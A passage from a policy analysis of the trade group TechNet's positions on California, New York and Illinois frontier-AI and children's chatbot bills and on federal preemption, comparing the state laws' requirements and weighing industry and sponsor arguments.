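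Anthropic, itself an AI developer, supported the main argument. It said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without the law, competition could tempt them to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that Anthropic had done safety testing while remaining "a profitable and fast-growing company", so other large companies could do it too. Anthropic had an interest in the bill passing, since a rule that matches one company's existing practice costs its competitors more. It shared TechNet's worry that the bill might miss some powerful models, but it blamed the computing threshold and welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies.

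Anthropic was probably a TechNet member when it took this position. TechNet announced Anthropic's membership in an undated statement. The statement's place in TechNet's newest-first list of announcements suggests that it is older than the one welcoming Cohere and four others. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) dates that group's joining to 1 October 2024. TechNet has not announced that Anthropic left, but it does not usually announce departures.

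None of these supporters named TechNet. Wiener came closest to criticizing the industry in a statement to KQED, calling many AI companies' positions on safety hard to predict and praising Anthropic as the exception. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* listed TechNet among the bill's opponents, and its headline suggested that they had already got much of what they wanted.

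### The law in force

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), quotes the Working Group's three leaders as saying that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. One of them, Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

It is too early to say whether SB 53 has worked. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of safety incidents, and the attorney general must report on whistleblower complaints. Both will be anonymous, so the public may learn how many incidents occurred but not which developers were responsible. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers, which gives TechNet another chance to argue for a threshold based on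 risk. None of these reports has to measure compliance costs, so they will do little to settle the disagreement between Encode, which expected compliance to be cheap, and TechNet, which feared it would be burdensome.

### AB 1064 and children's chatbots

Bauer-Kahan also authored AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. The bill dealt with companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. Its final version would have barred companies from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

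TechNet campaigned against AB 1064 more visibly than it had against SB 53, and ran advertisements against it in September 2025. After Newsom vetoed the bill in October, TechNet said it had threatened "students' access to valuable AI-driven learning tools", as well as potentially life-saving medical treatments and crisis services. Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest, did not explain how, but two coalition letters he had signed contain the reasoning.

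In August, CCIA (2025) and four other organisations, including TechNet, attacked a loose definition. A companion chatbot was then any system that gave adaptive, human-like responses and would foreseeably meet a user's social needs, show human-like features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The coalition argued that this could include an ordinary customer service bot, which often has a name and remembers earlier conversations. It asked for an exclusion, and Bauer-Kahan granted one. She also narrowed the definition. The chatbot now had to "simulate a sustained humanlike relationship" and do all of the following:

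- remember earlier interactions in order to personalise the conversation and keep it going;
- ask unprompted questions about emotions;
- sustain a continuing dialogue about personal matters.

The same five organisations asked for a veto anyway. In their September letter, CCIA (2025) and the others welcomed the amendments but repeated that the bill might cover "effectively all chatbots". They argued that most chatbots would meet the conditions on memory and personal dialogue, which is plausible for general-purpose assistants. Their argument about emotional questions was much weaker. They suggested that a bot asking whether a user needs anything is asking about a desire, and that a desire is an emotion, but then almost any polite question would count. They never discussed the requirement that a chatbot simulate a humanlike relationship, which a program that drills students in algebra would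 not meet. They also reused the tech support bot as an example of overreach after acknowledging that the new text excluded customer service bots.

TechNet's claim about learning tools was therefore fair in August but exaggerated by the time of the veto. It was still unclear whether the bill covered some products. The coalition's example was a chatbot that prompts a child to keep a mental health journal, which might well ask unprompted questions about feelings. A company unsure whether its tutoring assistant was covered might also have blocked minors or demanded proof of age, and the coalition was right that age checks reduce users' privacy.

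The coalition also made a constitutional argument that deserved an answer. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the coalition argued that the state likewise could not keep 16- and 17-year-olds from a wide range of speech by chatbots. But its description of the prohibition left out the exception for chatbots that were not foreseeably capable of the listed harms.

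The economic estimates were the weakest part of the letters. The coalition calculated that the bill could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. It took forecasts that AI would add between 1 and 15 percent to economic output, applied them to the state's tax revenue of about $266 billion, and assumed that California would lose the main gains because the bill "effectively banned" most practical uses of AI. A bill about children's companion chatbots was very unlikely to have that effect. For a lower estimate of $44 million a year, the coalition assumed that companies would move 2,000 jobs out of the state. It gave no evidence that they would, and moving staff would not have let a company offer prohibited chatbots to children in California.

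Newsom agreed with the coalition that the bill was too broad. He wrote in his veto message that he supported its aim but feared its broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using such tools altogether. His agreement shows that TechNet's concern was not a fringe view, even if its examples were overstated.

Boykin had promised to work with policymakers on "a more balanced approach". The following January, TechNet (2026) led a coalition letter against SB 300, which would have expanded SB 243, California's separate 2025 law on companion chatbots. TechNet asked legislators not to change the existing law until the state had enforced or interpreted it.

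## New York's RAISE Act and the call for one national framework

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It was the stricter of the two bills until Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote it to resemble California's law. Alex Bores and the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, blamed pressure from the technology industry for the changes. TechNet appears to have taken little public part in that fight, but it has asked Congress for a single national law that would override state laws like RAISE.

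### What Hochul changed

Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the Senate passed the bill on 12 June by a near-unanimous vote. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, even if they had no revenue. It required them to publish a detailed safety policy and barred them from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

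Bores told Transformer that companies had not honored the spirit of the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He said they were skipping safety checks and releasing models without publishing safety information. He wanted a legal minimum so that a company under pressure to meet profit targets or raise money would not skimp on safety.

New York's governor can in effect negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. According to Fox News, Hochul proposed in December to remove the ban on releasing dangerous models, reduce the penalties and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents. The final agreement kept the 72-hour deadline. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the two sponsors, also highlights a new enforcement office in the Department of Financial Services. Fees on developers fund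 the office, which can issue regulations.

The release ban was dropped, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties now apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would not cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which Transformer gave as an example of a developer thought to be training large models without revenue.

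### The charge of industry pressure

When news of the rewrite broke, Gounardes wrote that New York could either lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" who wanted Washington to block state laws. A week later, he and Bores presented the signed law as a victory over "tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" who had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. Neither statement names TechNet.

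Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Bores compared such tactics to those of the tobacco and oil industries. He was most critical of California venture capital groups, which he said had declined to comment on early drafts and then paid to defeat the bill.

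It is harder to show that this pressure caused the rewrite. By December, California had enacted SB 53. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, argued that matching that law would help create a national standard. Hochul's office cited an "absence of federal leadership" and said that New York's approach should be a model for the country. Hochul may have found the argument for a national standard persuasive, feared the industry's money, or both.

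The sponsors also accused opponents of lying. After Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary AI code, Gounardes (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, said with Bores that the industry's claim that leading developers could not follow rules like RAISE "was always a lie". The signatures are good evidence that large developers can meet such standards, but they do not show that anyone lied. A company may also reasonably accept a voluntary code while objecting to a law with fines. The statement was about the industry at large, although Amazon and OpenAI have both been TechNet members.

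### TechNet's absence from the New York campaign

TechNet did not sign the main coalition letter against RAISE, sent in May 2025. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* lists eight organisations and one individual as signatories, including CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association, both of which had signed letters with TechNet in California. The signatories objected to independent audits, to liability for misuse by third parties, and to fines based on a developer's computing costs and staff numbers. The version that passed had fixed maximum fines instead.

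Other associations then separately asked Hochul for a veto. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) wrote for the trade association NetChoice that RAISE would add to a "harmful patchwork" of state rules. CCIA (2025) complained that developers would be liable for conduct they could not control. The Consumer Technology Association had already opposed the bill in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), a few days before it passed.

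TechNet does not appear to have published any position on RAISE, before or after Hochul signed it. Its letterhead lists ten offices, none of them in New York, which may be part of the reason. It may still have lobbied privately, but without evidence of that, the sponsors' accusations about RAISE should not be extended to TechNet. (Tech:NYC, which opposed the June version and welcomed the final one, is a separate organisation despite the similar name.)

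The same caution applies to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. Bores says backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, financed a $100 million advertising campaign targeting him. He told Rolling Stone that the campaign was also "a message to the governor". OpenAI's membership in TechNet does not make its president's political spending TechNet's.

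### TechNet's case for one national law

TechNet's main reply to state AI safety bills is that Congress should set one national standard. TechNet's *2026 Federal Policy Principles* (2026) call for federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Otherwise, TechNet argues, companies will have to follow differing state laws at the same time, which the industry calls a patchwork. In October 2025, TechNet (2025) told the White House's science office that fragmented state laws, combined with outdated federal rules, "slow AI adoption and weaken U.S. leadership".

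The argument has support outside the industry. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the National Governors Association wants a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children. Catastrophes caused by frontier models are national risks by almost any definition. A developer also releases the same model across the country, so one state's rules can affect customers in other states.

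TechNet is much less specific about what the national law should require. Its principles would allow extra disclosure rules for high-risk uses of AI that existing law does not cover. TechNet also says that any transparency rules should require developers to give businesses that deploy their models the information needed to comply with the law. It wants audit requirements to be reasonable and to apply only to systems already on the market.

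But the principles call mandatory independent audits premature, and they oppose shutdown requirements and lawsuits by private individuals. They say the AI risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, should remain voluntary. They do not endorse the central requirements of SB 53 and RAISE, which are to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents.

The principles say that where federal law "already addresses a given harm or risk", it should preempt "additional or inconsistent" state regulation, but they do not name the state AI laws that should be preempted. Preempting "additional" regulation would override a stricter state rule even if a company could easily obey both it and the federal law. A weak federal law on catastrophic risk could therefore displace SB 53 and RAISE.

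TechNet has supported federal proposals that would do little to fill the gap. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes TechNet among 25 supporters of Senator Ted Cruz's framework and his SANDBOX Act. The act would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations while they test AI products, but it would not add safety duties for frontier developers.

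TechNet also welcomed the White House's leadership on AI when President Trump released his legislative framework in March 2026. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes the framework's request that Congress preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens". On frontier models, The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that national security agencies gain enough expertise to understand the models' capabilities and plan for the risks, in consultation with developers. This would give the task to the government without imposing a duty on developers. In its response, TechNet asked for a focus on high-risk uses and national security, standards developed by NIST, and a national policy that avoids conflicting state laws, but it did not say which of those standards should be binding.

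### The critics' answer

The state bills' sponsors object to blocking state laws before Congress has put equivalent duties in their place, not to federal regulation itself. Wiener has said he would prefer a strong federal law, and Bores told Transformer that the best version of RAISE would be a federal one, but that "the optimal version is one that exists". Gounardes doubted that Congress could pass anything.

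In May 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years. Gounardes and Bores warned that the proposal would leave a "10-year regulatory vacuum" while the technology changed rapidly (Gounardes, 2025, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*). They did not mention TechNet.

Encode also campaigned against the moratorium, as part of a coalition of more than 130 organisations that wrote to senators on 30 June. By then, the Senate version would have lasted five years and exempted child safety laws and other general laws, but only if they did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. The coalition argued that laws written specifically for AI would fail that test, and that companies could use the test to challenge almost any state law in court. It also disputed that the moratorium would end the patchwork of state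 laws, because the restrictions were tied to a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, and states with enough money could decline the funding and keep their laws. The coalition blamed large technology companies in general, not TechNet.

The moratorium failed on 1 July. Later that year, Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, an attempt that LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) dates to 20 November. That also failed, as SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) notes.

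The criticism that TechNet's principles would create a regulatory vacuum is only partly accurate, because TechNet asks for a federal framework alongside preemption. But the critics are right that if Congress enacted the principles as written, large developers would no longer have to publish safety frameworks or report incidents under state law, and no equivalent federal duty would replace those requirements.

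SB 53 offers another way to avoid duplicate rules. California can designate a substantially equivalent federal standard, and a developer that follows it then complies with the state requirement. New York has a similar clause, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. These clauses would give companies much of what they want from a single standard while keeping state rules until a comparable federal one exists. They would provide less certainty than preemption, because each state would decide which federal standards qualified.

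### Testing the patchwork argument

The patchwork argument is a prediction about cost, and the frontier AI laws are now similar enough to test part of it. The table uses the law firm's comparison and includes Illinois' SB 315, which the legislature sent to the governor on 26 June 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as signed | Illinois SB 315, as sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|---|
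| Models covered | More than 10^26 computing operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with more duties for large developers |

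The three measures also define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. A developer can meet both reporting deadlines by filing within 72 hours everywhere, and the differences in penalties do not require it to change its conduct. None of the differences in the table forces a company to break one state's law to follow another's. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the final RAISE Act for "reducing patchwork policy".

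Developers still face some extra costs because they must deal with different agencies, pay fees in only some states, and follow different whistleblower rules. Illinois also departed from the shared model within a year by adding audits, so the industry's fear that the laws will diverge is reasonable. But most of the extra costs fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

TechNet's argument is stronger for AI regulation as a whole. Fox News reported that Will Scharf, a senior Trump adviser, said states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills. These cover many subjects besides frontier safety, and a company selling chatbots or hiring software may face rules that differ much more than SB 53 and RAISE do. That would justify a national law on those products, but not one that overrides frontier laws that already match closely.

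### TechNet in Illinois

The clearest record of TechNet's lobbying on frontier models in 2026 comes from Illinois. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reported that Jarrett Catlin, TechNet's state AI policy adviser, testified in April. He said that separate state laws were difficult for smaller companies, and that Illinois risked becoming a "compliance outlier" that some companies might leave.

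The hearing covered several bills, so his warning was not necessarily about frontier safety alone. One bill applied to chatbot developers with as little as $25 million in revenue, which made the concern about smaller companies more plausible for that bill. The frontier bills' $500 million threshold largely addressed that concern.

At the same hearing, a senator presented a bill that OpenAI had initiated. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a transparency report and met safety requirements set by the European Union or agreed with a federal agency. OpenAI, which had joined TechNet, was therefore promoting a state AI law while TechNet warned against separate state laws.

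In May, TechNet representative Ninia Linero objected to SB 315's audits, telling a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of the bill, which passed the Senate 52 to 5.

Linero's complaint had merit, because no established national standard for such audits existed. NetChoice (2026) made the same point more strongly, calling compliance "impossible". But amendments that week had already specified who could conduct an audit, what it should examine and how to protect confidential information. They also delayed the requirement until 2028. It was still unclear whether a deadline would encourage auditors and standards to develop, or force companies to pay for audits of little value. The argument also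 depends partly on what kind of standards TechNet wants. In October, TechNet (2026) urged NIST to keep its draft standards for testing AI models flexible.

No critic appears to have attacked TechNet by name over its Illinois testimony. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, defended audits and transparency as "foundational safeguards" but rejected the idea of a simple conflict between industry and regulators.

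### Federal proposals with binding duties

Congress has since considered proposals that would combine preemption with obligations. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and that industry, labour and civil society groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. TechNet said the draft should help advance a "long-overdue conversation", but did not endorse it.

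Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Capitol Releases, it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The sponsors also narrowed its preemption of state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it an improvement but still objected that it would preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

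The bill therefore addresses much of the critics' complaint about preemption without duties. It also tests TechNet's support for a national law, because it includes the mandatory audits that TechNet's principles call premature. TechNet welcomed the "continued evolution of the conversation" and called the earlier draft a constructive starting point. It neither endorsed the bill nor publicly rejected the audits. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

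In October, responding to Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Londono argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal law would help only if it preempted state laws. TechNet sent its own recommendations to the White House's new Super Intelligence Force on 12 November ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Later that month, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, as leading the industry's side of the preemption fight.

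A Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating preemption in early December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The amended RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
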